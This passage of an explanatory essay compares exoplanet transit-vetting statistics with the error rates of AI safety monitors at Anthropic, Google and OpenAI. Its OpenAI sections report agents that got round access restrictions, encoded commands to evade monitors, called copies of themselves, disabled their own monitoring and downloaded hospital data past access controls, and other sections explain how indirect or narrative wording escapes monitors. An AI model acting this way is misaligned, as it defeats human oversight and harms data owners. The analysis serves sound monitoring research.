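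Of the 172 candidates, 127 were already on the official TESS list. The researchers inspected the other 45 by eye. None was an obvious false alarm, but seven seemed to come from neighbouring stars, and 21 looked especially promising. The rules had rejected three confirmed planets with weak signals, but all three passed the same rules when the researchers used two-minute data instead of the longer exposures from the main search.

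Fixed thresholds don't transfer perfectly to new stars. When Kunimoto and colleagues applied the same thresholds to 300,000 larger and hotter stars, completeness hardly changed, but the share of simulated false alarms that passed rose twelvefold, from 0.09% to 1.12%. They still consider the thresholds usable for both groups, and they advise users to adjust them to their own data.

### Learned classifiers

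A learned classifier learns its criteria from labelled examples. Astronet-Triage-v2, a neural network of this kind for TESS data, rejects noise and ordinary stellar variability. It works well as an early stage, but people or further software have to check what it passes, because it can't separate planets from most eclipsing binaries and doesn't examine the pixels for light from other stars. The TESS Faint Star Search took signals that had passed the first version of the network, applied rules modelled on the Robovetter, and then made some manual checks. This combination has supplied more than 3,400 entries on the official TESS list, about 45% of the total.

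ExoMiner++ attempts the full classification of a signal as planet or non-planet. Each of its branches processes one kind of evidence that an expert would consult, such as the folded light curve, the odd and even dips, or the difference image. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026) extended the model from the stars that TESS samples every two minutes to the much larger number in its full-frame images, and added a map of the positions and brightness of neighbouring stars. The earlier version had no input showing whether a crowded field contained another star bright enough to cause the dip.

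The map leaves out neighbours that are too faint to cause the observed dip. Even if a neighbour disappeared completely, it could not dim the combined light by more than its own share, so a star more than 100 times fainter than the target cannot cause a 1% dip. The Robovetter's tests use the same physical reasoning, but here it only determines the network's input, and the network learns how much weight to give that input.

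Martinho and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This number summarises how reliability changes as the threshold moves and completeness rises. The result is strong but depends on the proportion of planets in the test set, and planets may be much rarer among raw detections.

The quality of the labels sets another limit. Martinho and colleagues took their planets and many of their false positives from the records of the TESS follow-up programme, and their eclipsing binaries from a published catalogue. Their examples of non-transit signals came from TESS-ExoClass, a partly automated vetter based on the Robovetter and a similar program. If TESS-ExoClass wrongly rejected a faint planet, ExoMiner++ would learn to reject others like it, and a test with labels from the same source would score those rejections as correct. Labels of confirmed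 planets can be wrong too, as the three doubtful Kepler planets suggest. If five of every 100 supposed planets in a test set were really binaries, a perfect classifier would appear to miss 5% of planets.

Martinho and colleagues consider it crucial to keep such label noise low, but they can't remove errors that nobody has discovered. Injected planets avoid this problem because researchers know which signals they added, but an artificial transit is only as realistic as the model used to create it. Kepler's injected planets, for instance, did not reproduce the small changes in transit depth that occur when a planet crosses a star's pulsating or bubbling surface.

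## Vetting the flags an AI monitor raises

AI companies run their least expensive monitors first, much as LEO-Vetter leaves its slow image test until last. A small classifier scores all the traffic, a language model reads what the classifier flags, and people review some of what remains. Anthropic and Google have published figures on the first two stages, and OpenAI has published figures on the last two.

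### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token *t* = σ(*w* · *x*ₜ + *b*₀)

Here *x*ₜ stands for the activations at that token, *w* for the weights and *b*₀ for a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

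Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer as it appears. An exchange that ends in weapons instructions may begin with ordinary chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful, so that it isn't penalised for rating the ordinary opening as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't raise a flag.

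### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's system blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first version ran one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A later design put two language-model classifiers in sequence. The first was a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the larger one on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because it had to read everything. The current design replaces the first classifier with a probe that passes on 5.5% of the traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of the earlier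 figure, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The final score is a weighted average of the two stages, with 55% from the first-stage probe and 45% from the larger second-stage classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore kept about 0.9% of the queries it received.

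The 0.05% of queries refused includes any real attacks, so it is an upper limit on the share wrongly refused. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, it would mean 50,000 refusals. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt, at most 100 of those refusals could be correct, a reliability of no more than 0.2%. That many false flags may be tolerable when a flag only withholds an answer, but they would overwhelm reviewers who had to read every flag.

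The improvement on 0.38% is also smaller than it looks. That figure came from about 19 conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries on live traffic. The two-classifier cascade refused 0.036%, slightly less than the version with the probe. The probe's advantages are that it uses little compute and is more resistant to attack.

### Google's cascade

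In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini services.

Their cascade passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the prompts in between to a language model. The best results came from sending about 8% of prompts to the language model. A cascade could make fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. This cascade shares a weakness with the *StepShield* cascade, because the probe's most confident mistakes never reach the language model, whereas in Anthropic's system everything above the threshold does.

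To set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues count the false-flag rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because attacks are so rare. This weighting implies a view of what each error costs. If a miss costs *M* and a false flag costs *K*, the expected cost per item is

*b* × *M* × (1 − *C*) + (1 − *b*) × *K* × *F*

A tenfold weight on *F* means (1 − *b*)*K* is ten times *bM*. At a base rate of one in a million, a miss would then have to be about 100,000 times as bad as a false flag.

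The error rates vary widely with the kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False flags** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
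| Attack requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attack requests hidden in a narrative | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged harmless security questions, such as how a famous breach had worked, 47 times as often as ordinary coding requests. The rates for harmless security conversations probably come from only 61 conversations, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/61. If so, the probe flagged seven of them and Flash flagged twelve.

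A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt missed 99% of the attack requests in prompts of up to a million tokens, because one short request hardly changes the average. Scoring a prompt by its most suspicious tokens solves this, but it gives chance fluctuations in long prompts many more opportunities to cross the threshold, a problem transit astronomers also face. One such probe wrongly flagged 1.1% of short coding requests and 82% of very long ones.

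A transit search needs its 7.1σ threshold for a similar reason, though this comparison is an inference. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If the windows were independent, keeping the false-flag rate for the whole prompt at 1% would require each window to have a false-flag chance of about one in nine million. The selected probe averages within ten-token windows, then takes the highest average, and its false-flag rate hardly rose as prompts got longer.

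### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI skips the low-compute first stage when it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a summary from one of the people who built the system, says that the company's most powerful models check 99.9% of this traffic, which in March 2026 meant GPT-5.4 Thinking. When a reader asked in the discussion below the summary whether a scheming model might decline to report itself, someone on OpenAI's side replied that several monitors, some of them older models, read every trajectory.

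The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning and tool outputs. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the results for the first five months. Out of tens of millions of trajectories, none from real use reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, and many of those were tests by OpenAI's red team.

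These numbers imply one moderate alert per 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories, or about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. The absence of top-severity alerts in 10 million trajectories would put their rate below about three in 10 million, at 95% confidence. The events that should trigger these alerts could be more common, depending on how many the monitor misses.

In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then gave up and found a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. The monitor also found agents that encoded commands to get past other monitors, called copies of themselves to avoid restrictions,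 and tried to upload files to the public internet.

### A weak test of completeness

The monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, and a monitor is likely to catch the same conspicuous cases.

An invented example shows how misleading the result could be. Suppose that agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times conspicuously and 80 times subtly. The monitor catches all the conspicuous cases and eight of the subtle ones. Employees notice and report ten of the conspicuous cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged all ten cases that employees reported and 18 others, yet its completeness is only 28%.

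Ten reports are also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all misbehaviour, finding no misses among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a completeness as low as 74%. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure its miss rate on open-ended traffic, and doing so would take more targeted tests, such as planted cases.

OpenAI's test of its newer monitor for long-running agents has a similar limitation, because the company could only replay misbehaviour that somebody had already found. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes the company's account of replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

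A monitor also can't catch anything in traffic it doesn't cover. The 0.1% of coding traffic outside OpenAI's coverage would amount to at least 10,000 trajectories over the five months, mostly from unusual or local setups, where agents may behave differently. A bigger gap became visible later. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 incidents of misaligned agents, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company discovered or disclosed most of them only months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right.

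OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, so the earlier 99.9% figure covered only one kind of use. Outsiders noticed some incidents first. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board, which the company acknowledged after others had reported it. Agents can also reduce coverage by disabling their own monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that two agents did this during routine tasks.

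Coverage is also uneven for OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor can stop an agent for some types of request, can only send an alert for others, and does not cover an older interface. Because the monitor runs in parallel with the agent, it may stop a session only after the harmful action is complete.

### Causes of false flags

OpenAI tells its customers that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, but does not prove that anyone did something wrong. Astronomers treat a planet candidate in much the same way. Many false flags have recognisable causes, some of which resemble those that transit tests detect. The matches in the table are inferences from how the tests work, not proposals from either field.

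| Cause of the false flag | Closest transit test | Possible check on AI traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted or retrieved text | Shift in position | Find out who produced the harmful passage |
| Test traffic | Match with a known source | Compare the account, time and wording with a register of tests |
| A topic in the news | Skye, which counts dips on the same day | Group flags by topic and day |
| Alarming words in an ordinary request | Second version of the light curve | Reword the request and score it again |
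| Clumsy agent error | Consistency of the dips, in part | Run the same task again |
| Authorised security work | None | Ask for proof of permission |
| Fiction | None | Judge whether the instructions would work in reality |

The position test carries over well. Just as Kepler's software compared images from during and outside a dip, a monitor could score a conversation with and without the suspicious passage. If the score drops sharply when a retrieved web page is removed, that page is the source of the flag. Agent logs usually record whether text came from the user, the model or a tool, but not who wrote a passage that the user pasted into a message. A request can also be unsafe even if someone else wrote the pasted text, as when a user pastes another person's malware and asks for improvements.

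Matching flags against known sources should work for tests on a register. It would have removed many of OpenAI's moderate alerts, but not the prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know that the nuclear classifier was running.

Skye's logic is less safe for AI monitoring because it relies on planets transiting independently, whereas people influence one another. A surge of similar flags may follow a news story, but it may also mean that a working attack prompt is spreading. A reviewer can therefore examine the flags as a group but shouldn't discard them.

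If a monitor flags a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), the equivalent of the Robovetter's second light curve would be to replace "kill" with "stop" and see whether the flag disappears. With current monitors, this test could also clear real attackers. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote harmful requests at three levels of directness without changing their intent. Llama Guard 3, a widely used monitor, flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones.

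Agent errors are harder to match. Deleting a database even once does enough damage to matter, so a monitor can't wait for three occurrences as a transit search does. Engineers can, however, rerun the same task, which astronomers can't do with a star. Misbehaviour that recurs is less likely to be an accident. Forlini describes a model that, on 27 occasions during training, left itself notes to disregard its usual constraints.

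Even with the full record, reviewers may disagree about whether an agent was confused. In one case OpenAI published, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to answer with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI saw this as extreme confusion, but a reader discussing *How we monitor internal coding agents* thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

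Proof that security work was authorised has to come from outside the conversation, during follow-up, because the commands in a break-in look the same whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. In the same way, an object's mass can't be read from its light curve.

Fiction has no counterpart in transit vetting because stars don't produce real signals disguised as invented ones. A thriller may describe a bomb without giving usable instructions, but a request can also wrap real instructions in a story. In the last row of the Gemini table, the probe missed more than 40% of such requests. Excusing anything that looks like fiction would cause even more of them to be missed.

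### Shared false flags

The Gemini error rates suggest that a probe and a language model wrongly flag many of the same inputs, since both tend to misclassify harmless security questions.

A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose that 1% of harmless traffic is security questions and the rest is ordinary coding requests, and that the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash err independently within each group. The probe would flag 0.76% of this traffic, and Flash would flag 0.44% if it read everything. But Flash would flag 1.5% of the items the probe flags, about three and a half times its usual rate. Security questions would account for 9% of the probe's false flags and 82% of the false flags that both raise.

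The cascade example in the first section assumed a much larger increase, a factor of 20, when its stages shared mistakes. The increase here comes only from the mix of easy and difficult traffic, and similar training data could add to it. Sorting the surviving flags by topic might therefore reveal clusters, just as sorting Kepler's detections by period revealed the spike at 372 days.

### Shared misses

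The effect of shared misses depends on how monitors are combined. Suppose two monitors each catch 40% of harmful requests. If both must flag an item, as in a cascade, they catch 16% when their misses are independent and 40% when their misses are identical. If a flag from either is enough, as with parallel monitors, they catch 64% when their misses are independent but only 40% when they are identical. Companies that add parallel monitors to close gaps therefore need ones that miss different requests.

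Karne tested whether they do. Karne took 647 harmful requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version, and recorded which ones Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, would answer. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a milder one. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one of its answers was harmful. Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary conversations.

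| Monitor | Indirect requests that the model refuses: share flagged | Indirect requests that the model answers: share flagged | Missed among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard (a probe-like method) | 66% | 24% | 261 |

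Every monitor did better on requests that the model would have refused anyway, and catching those adds little. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Changing Qwen3Guard's activations to resemble those for blunter text, without changing the text itself, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap between refused and answered requests was small when the requests were indirect, but it flagged 78% of the direct requests that the model refused and 39% of those that the model answered.

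Stacking monitors barely helped. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed requests independently, both would miss about 79 of the 344 requests. The best of all 21 pairs missed 108. Because either monitor could raise a flag, that pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary conversations. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held the total false-flag rate at 1%, no such pair beat the best single monitor, and a stack of all seven missed 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

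These monitors read only the request. Anthropic's classifiers also read the answer, which may contain plainly harmful instructions even when the request is mildly worded. Such extra evidence could break the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely on attack attempts than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also caught more attacks than combining the two classifiers. However, agreeing less closely doesn't make the probe and classifier independent, and the comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the stages share false flags.

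A probe may also repeat the judgement of the model it is supposed to check. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with each model's own refusals, counting each refusal as a flag. Any monitor catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall, so they set every threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. They tested 15 open models on 2,248 prompts whose wording made harmful requests look innocent or harmless ones look alarming.

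The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 44% when it read the activations just before the model began its reply, but only 23% when it read them at the end of the request. The higher rate seems to come mostly from reading the model's decision to refuse. Across 30 ways of reading activations, those that followed this decision more closely tended to gain more over the model's refusals (a rank correlation of 0.83). Part of the gain was an artefact of scoring, because a list of stock phrases determined what counted as a refusal. Only 13 of 135 audited replies that had been scored as answers gave harmful help.

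Llama Guard 3, which does not use the model's activations, caught 39.5% in the same test. It did much worse on Karne's indirect requests, so the ranking of monitors depends heavily on the test set.

### Fewer misses or fewer false flags

Switching to a different language model as the monitor often reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Across the 22 models in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, those with fewer misses tended to raise more false flags (a correlation of −0.54). The correlation is only moderate, so a better model can reduce both, and a few of those tested did.

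The monitors' results also depended on their instructions. When they had to quote evidence for each flag, they missed fewer breaches of safety rules but flagged many more harmless responses, perhaps because alarming phrases are easy to quote. Requiring quotes helped little with sycophancy and bias, which may be spread across a whole answer. Asking a language model for reasons therefore changes what it flags, whereas the Robovetter can record a reason for each rejection without changing its decisions.

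Training can also move errors from one kind of traffic to another. Mishra and colleagues trained some probes on many harmless requests that sound alarming, and these probes became much better at telling such requests from harmful ones. But at the threshold suited to that task, one of these probes flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), while the models themselves refused only 4% of these prompts.

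In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, training a small model on examples of insecure code reduced its misses on that task from 59% to zero, with only 3% false flags. The same model missed 86% of coding answers that gamed their specification. After training on every category, the miss rate for specification gaming was 70%, compared with 49% before any training.

Karne had more success by varying the wording of both harmful and harmless training requests. Among indirect harmful requests that the model answers, the share Qwen3Guard caught rose from 24% to 98% after it was trained on blunt, direct and indirect versions of harmful requests. But it then also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles reduced this to 1.1%, and the monitor still caught 89% of the harmful ones. The more usual remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful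 requests. When Karne added 1,350 of these to a version trained only on the original wordings, it caught just 4% of the indirect harmful requests, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request is harmless.

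## Measuring a transit survey's errors

OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended traffic, because nobody has a full list of what that traffic contains. Transit surveys have the same problem, since nobody has a list of the planets in a telescope's data. Astronomers therefore make altered copies of the data where they know what there is to find. One copy contains artificial planets, and others contain no planets that the search could find. The same software then searches and vets the copies exactly as it did the original.

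### Planting artificial planets

To measure completeness, the Kepler team added one artificial transit signal to the pixels of each of 146,294 stars. According to Thompson and colleagues, the simulated planets varied at random, with orbital periods of up to 500 days and radii mostly between a quarter of Earth's and seven times Earth's. Because the signals went into the pixels, nearly every later step could damage them, including the oscillation-removal step that had distorted Kepler-10b's signal.

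The search recovered about 45,000 of the injected planets, and the Robovetter passed 85.2% of those. A planet must pass both stages to reach the catalogue, and each stage has its own completeness. At any signal strength, vetting lowered the share of injected planets that reached the catalogue by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Because so many of the injected planets had long periods, astronomers use the completeness for planets of a particular period and size instead of the overall average. Even then, the choice of what to inject can create misleading patterns. At the longest periods, the Robovetter seemed to reject large planets more often than small ones, although large planets cause deeper dips. The team had placed the largest artificial planets only around giant stars, which vary strongly over the few hours a transit lasts. The pattern was weaker among Sun-like stars.

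The test injected only one planet per star, so it also can't measure how much the search's completeness differs between stars. In a separate experiment, the team injected thousands of signals, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, into the light curves of a few individual stars and found that completeness varied significantly from one to another.

Completeness measured with regular transits does not apply to planets that transit at irregular times, such as those that orbit a pair of stars. The DR25 catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets that orbit a pair of stars.

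### Making data without planets

To measure effectiveness, astronomers need a large set of detections that they know to be false. The Kepler team produced one such set by inversion, turning every light curve upside down so that dips become peaks. The search looks only for dips, so it no longer finds real transits, but noise that rises and falls symmetrically still produces false detections.

The team produced another set by rearranging the data so that the fourth year came first, followed by the third, second and first. A planet's dips then no longer fall at equal intervals, but the glitches within each year stay intact, and unrelated glitches can still line up by chance.

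Neither method reproduces every kind of false alarm. Inversion keeps the spike at 372 days because the electronic noise that causes it is roughly symmetric. It loses the sudden drops in brightness caused by high-energy particles hitting a pixel, because these become sudden rises. Starspots and pulsations also change shape when inverted. Scrambling keeps the chance alignments of unrelated glitches but loses most of the 372-day spike, because the reordered noise seldom repeats at exactly that interval.

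In *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) attribute the overwhelming majority of Kepler's long-period false alarms to electronic noise and chance alignments. Inverting the light curves reproduces the noise, and scrambling them reproduces the chance alignments, so the Kepler team combined the two sets.

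The team had to clean both sets before using them. When an eclipse is inverted, the search can register the edges of the peak as dips. The Robovetter easily rejects inverted transits and eclipses, so leaving them in would have made it look more effective than it was. The team removed every detection on stars with known objects of interest or known eclipsing binaries. It also removed a few stars that naturally produce inverted eclipses, such as a binary in which one star's gravity briefly magnifies the light of the other.

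There were 14,953 detections left from inverted data and 13,782 from scrambled data. The Robovetter passed 119 of these 28,735 detections and rejected the rest, an effectiveness of 99.6%.

### From effectiveness to reliability

An effectiveness of 99.6% sounds excellent, but the share of candidates that are real also depends on how many false alarms the vetting had to remove. Suppose the real data contain *T* false alarms and vetting rejects a share *E* of them. The number rejected is

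*N*(rejected) = *E* × *T*

so *T* equals *N*(rejected) / *E*. The number that gets through is the difference between the two:

*N*(rejected) / *E* − *N*(rejected) = *N*(rejected) × (1 − *E*) / *E*

Dividing this by the number of candidates gives the share of candidates that are false alarms. The remaining share is the reliability:

*R* = 1 − (*N*(rejected) / *N*(candidates)) × (1 − *E*) / *E*

*R* is reliability against false alarms only, whereas *r* in Bayes' rule accounted for every kind of false flag. An eclipsing binary that passes the vetting therefore doesn't lower *R*.

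A survey might reject 10,000 false alarms and keep 200 candidates. If its effectiveness is 99%, the 10,000 are 99% of about 10,101 false alarms, so about 101 got through. Only about 99 of the 200 candidates are then real, a reliability of about 49%. If effectiveness is 99.5%, only about 50 false alarms got through, which reduces their share of the candidates from about half to a quarter and raises reliability to about 75%.

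At an effectiveness of 98%, the formula predicts 204 false alarms among 200 candidates, so reliability is negative. Thompson and colleagues explain that this can happen when the measured effectiveness is lower than the true one, meaning that the simulated false alarms were harder to reject than the real ones.

The formula reproduces the overall *R* of 97% that Thompson and colleagues report for DR25. The Robovetter vetted 32,534 TCEs, keeping 4,034 and rejecting 28,500. It also passed 119 of 28,735 simulated false alarms. The rejections include some eclipsing binaries, but for most periods and signal strengths they are mainly false alarms.

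The simulated false alarms have to be of the same kinds as the real ones, in the same proportions, but they don't have to be as numerous, because the formula uses only the fraction rejected. To check the match, the team compared how often real and simulated false alarms failed particular tests. The failure rates mostly agreed, especially at long periods, but differed by as much as 40% in some ranges of period, and the team called itself "cautiously satisfied".

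### Where Kepler's candidates are unreliable

For periods under 100 days, vetting kept more than 85% of the injected planets, and the catalogue is more than 98% reliable. Both figures are much lower for weak signals with long periods, the group that would include an Earth twin. In the table, "weak" means an MES below 10.

| DR25 detections | Completeness of vetting | Effectiveness | Reliability against false alarms |
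|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 99.6% | 97% |
| Weak, 200 to 500 days, all stars | 74% | 98.8% | 37% |
| Weak, 200 to 500 days, Sun-like stars | 76.7% | 98.9% | 50.5% |

Between the first two rows, effectiveness falls by less than one percentage point, while reliability falls by 60 points. Most of this difference comes from the number of false alarms per candidate. The whole catalogue has about seven rejected detections per candidate, but the figures in the second row imply about 50. Giant stars are noisier than Sun-like ones, and leaving them out improves the result.

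With so many false alarms per candidate, reliability is also hard to measure. For the weak, long-period signals, Thompson and colleagues found an effectiveness of 98.5% and a reliability of 24% using only the inverted data, and 99.1% and 51% using only the scrambled data. They suspect the true values lie in between. When they repeatedly drew a random half of the combined data, reliability averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

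Small numbers can explain that spread, since only about 55 of the 4,544 simulated false alarms in this group passed. Chance may also explain part of the gap between 24% and 51%. But inversion also reproduces the 372-day noise, which is hard to reject, while scrambling mostly leaves it out. More simulated data of the same kinds would reduce the chance variation but wouldn't show which mixture is right.

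Users who need a cleaner list can apply a stricter cut. The team ran the Robovetter 10,000 times with slightly altered measurements and scored each signal by the fraction of runs it passed. Among weak, long-period signals, keeping only those with scores above 0.6 raises reliability to 85%, and completeness stays above 50%.

Simulated data can reveal errors that manual review misses. The catalogue includes 47 high-scoring small candidates at distances from their stars where a planet could have liquid water. Ten were new, and a manual review found no obvious reason to reject any of them. The team still expects about 20% of these ten to be something other than a transit or an eclipse, but can't tell which.

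### A survey made mostly of weak signals

*NEMESIS* (Feliz, Maldonado Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) presents NEMESIS II, a TESS survey of M dwarfs within about 330 light-years of Earth. The team searched 213,658 light curves, each about 27 days long, and found 23,339 TCEs. After they applied LEO-Vetter's tests with a few changes, 558 detections remained.

They predict from scrambled data that 329 of the 558 survivors are false alarms, so fewer than half should be real transits or eclipses. Nearly all of the predicted false alarms are weak signals.

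| Strength of surviving detection | Detections | Predicted false alarms | Reliability against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MES of 8 or more | 150 | 14 | 91% |
| MES below 8 | 408 | 315 | 23% |

The survey accepted signals with an MES as low as 6.2. Kepler's minimum was 7.1, though the two programs calculate MES differently. An overall reliability of 41% describes neither group well.

The prediction depends on how realistic the scrambled data are. TESS circles the Earth twice during each 27-day observation, and Feliz and colleagues swapped the data from the two orbits in about a tenth of the light curves. About 31% of the scrambled light curves produced a TCE, compared with 11% of the real ones. The swap may therefore have created false alarms that the real data lack. If these are easy to reject, they make the vetting look more effective than it is.

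Two rough calculations show how much this could matter. Only 37 of 6,248 scrambled detections passed every test for false alarms, an effectiveness of 99.4%. With that figure and the survey's totals, the formula predicts about 135 false alarms. Scaling the 37 up to the full number of light curves instead gives about 390. The published figure of 329 lies between the two. Feliz and colleagues calculate reliability separately for different ranges of MES, which should limit the error from having the wrong mix of strong and weak signals.

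Their artificial planets were also easier to detect than real ones. They injected 19,728 planets into 137 light curves that covered the survey's range of noise. Every planet crossed the centre of its star, which gives the longest and deepest transit. The chosen stars had little light from neighbours, a condition that 65% of the searched light curves would have failed. Both choices make completeness look too high, so dividing the number of detections by it gives too few planets. Feliz and colleagues estimate an average of 0.81 ± 0.44 planets with periods of one to ten days per star, which they describe as a lower limit.

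Confirmed planets and candidates from the official TESS list passed the vetting at 1.01 ± 0.07 times the rate predicted from the injected planets. This independent check supports the measured completeness of the vetting, at least for planets that earlier searches could also find.

Feliz and colleagues used both kinds of simulated data to decide whether to keep one of LEO-Vetter's tests, which rejects a signal if a transit model doesn't fit much better than a straight line. The test would have removed 33 of the 37 scrambled false alarms that passed everything else, but it would also have rejected 221 of 234 weak injected planets, so they left it out.

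The paper's title announces 262 planet candidates. Feliz and colleagues selected these from the survivors with a statistical analysis that assumes each signal is a real eclipse or transit of some kind, so it can't screen out noise. Of the 262, 232 are new, and 207 of the new ones have an MES below 8. If the 23% reliability applies to these 207 too, about 160 of them are noise. Feliz and colleagues recommend the 25 stronger new candidates as the best targets for follow-up.

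### Checking one telescope with a better one

In *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars*, Dallas, Mullally and colleagues (2026) tested their vetting on real false alarms instead of simulated ones. TESS has observed many of the stars that Kepler watched for four years. Kepler's aperture was 95 centimetres wide, while each TESS camera's is only 10 centimetres, so Kepler's data can usually show whether a short-period TESS detection is real.

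Dallas and colleagues searched 324,530 TESS light curves of 185,422 such stars. Kepler had found no object of interest around 177,850 of them. These stars served as the control group, because any detection around them is almost certainly false. Kepler had found at least one object of interest around each of the other 7,572 stars.

After discarding the weakest detections, Dallas and colleagues had 1,894 that matched a known signal and 72,886 from the control group. They vetted these with exoVetter, which combines tests from several earlier programs. It kept 1,427 of the known signals, or 75%, and removed 99.8% of the control detections. Yet only 69% of the 2,064 detections that passed matched a known signal.

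The control group accounts for only part of this. Of its detections, 159 survived, and if these were the only unmatched survivors, reliability would be 90%. The other 478 unmatched survivors came from stars with an entry in Kepler's list, but their periods or timing didn't match a known signal. The 99.8% effectiveness figure excludes them.

Many of the 478 are probably not noise. Vetting passed about 10% of the unmatched detections on stars in Kepler's list but only 0.2% of those on control stars, although the noise should be similar in both groups. Dallas and colleagues suggest that the search often recorded a binary's two eclipses as separate detections, which would leave the second unmatched. The 69% may therefore understate the share of survivors that are real eclipses or transits, but it overstates the share that are planets, because the known signals include eclipsing binaries.

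Dallas and colleagues also chose their thresholds and scored them on the same detections, so they present the results as a calibration, not an independent test. One threshold looks suspicious because it passes signals that score below 30 or above 245, although higher scores on that test are supposed to indicate noise. The upper range may have a physical explanation, such as very deep eclipses, or it may fit only this sample. Choosing the thresholds on half of the stars and scoring them on the other half would help show which explanation is right.

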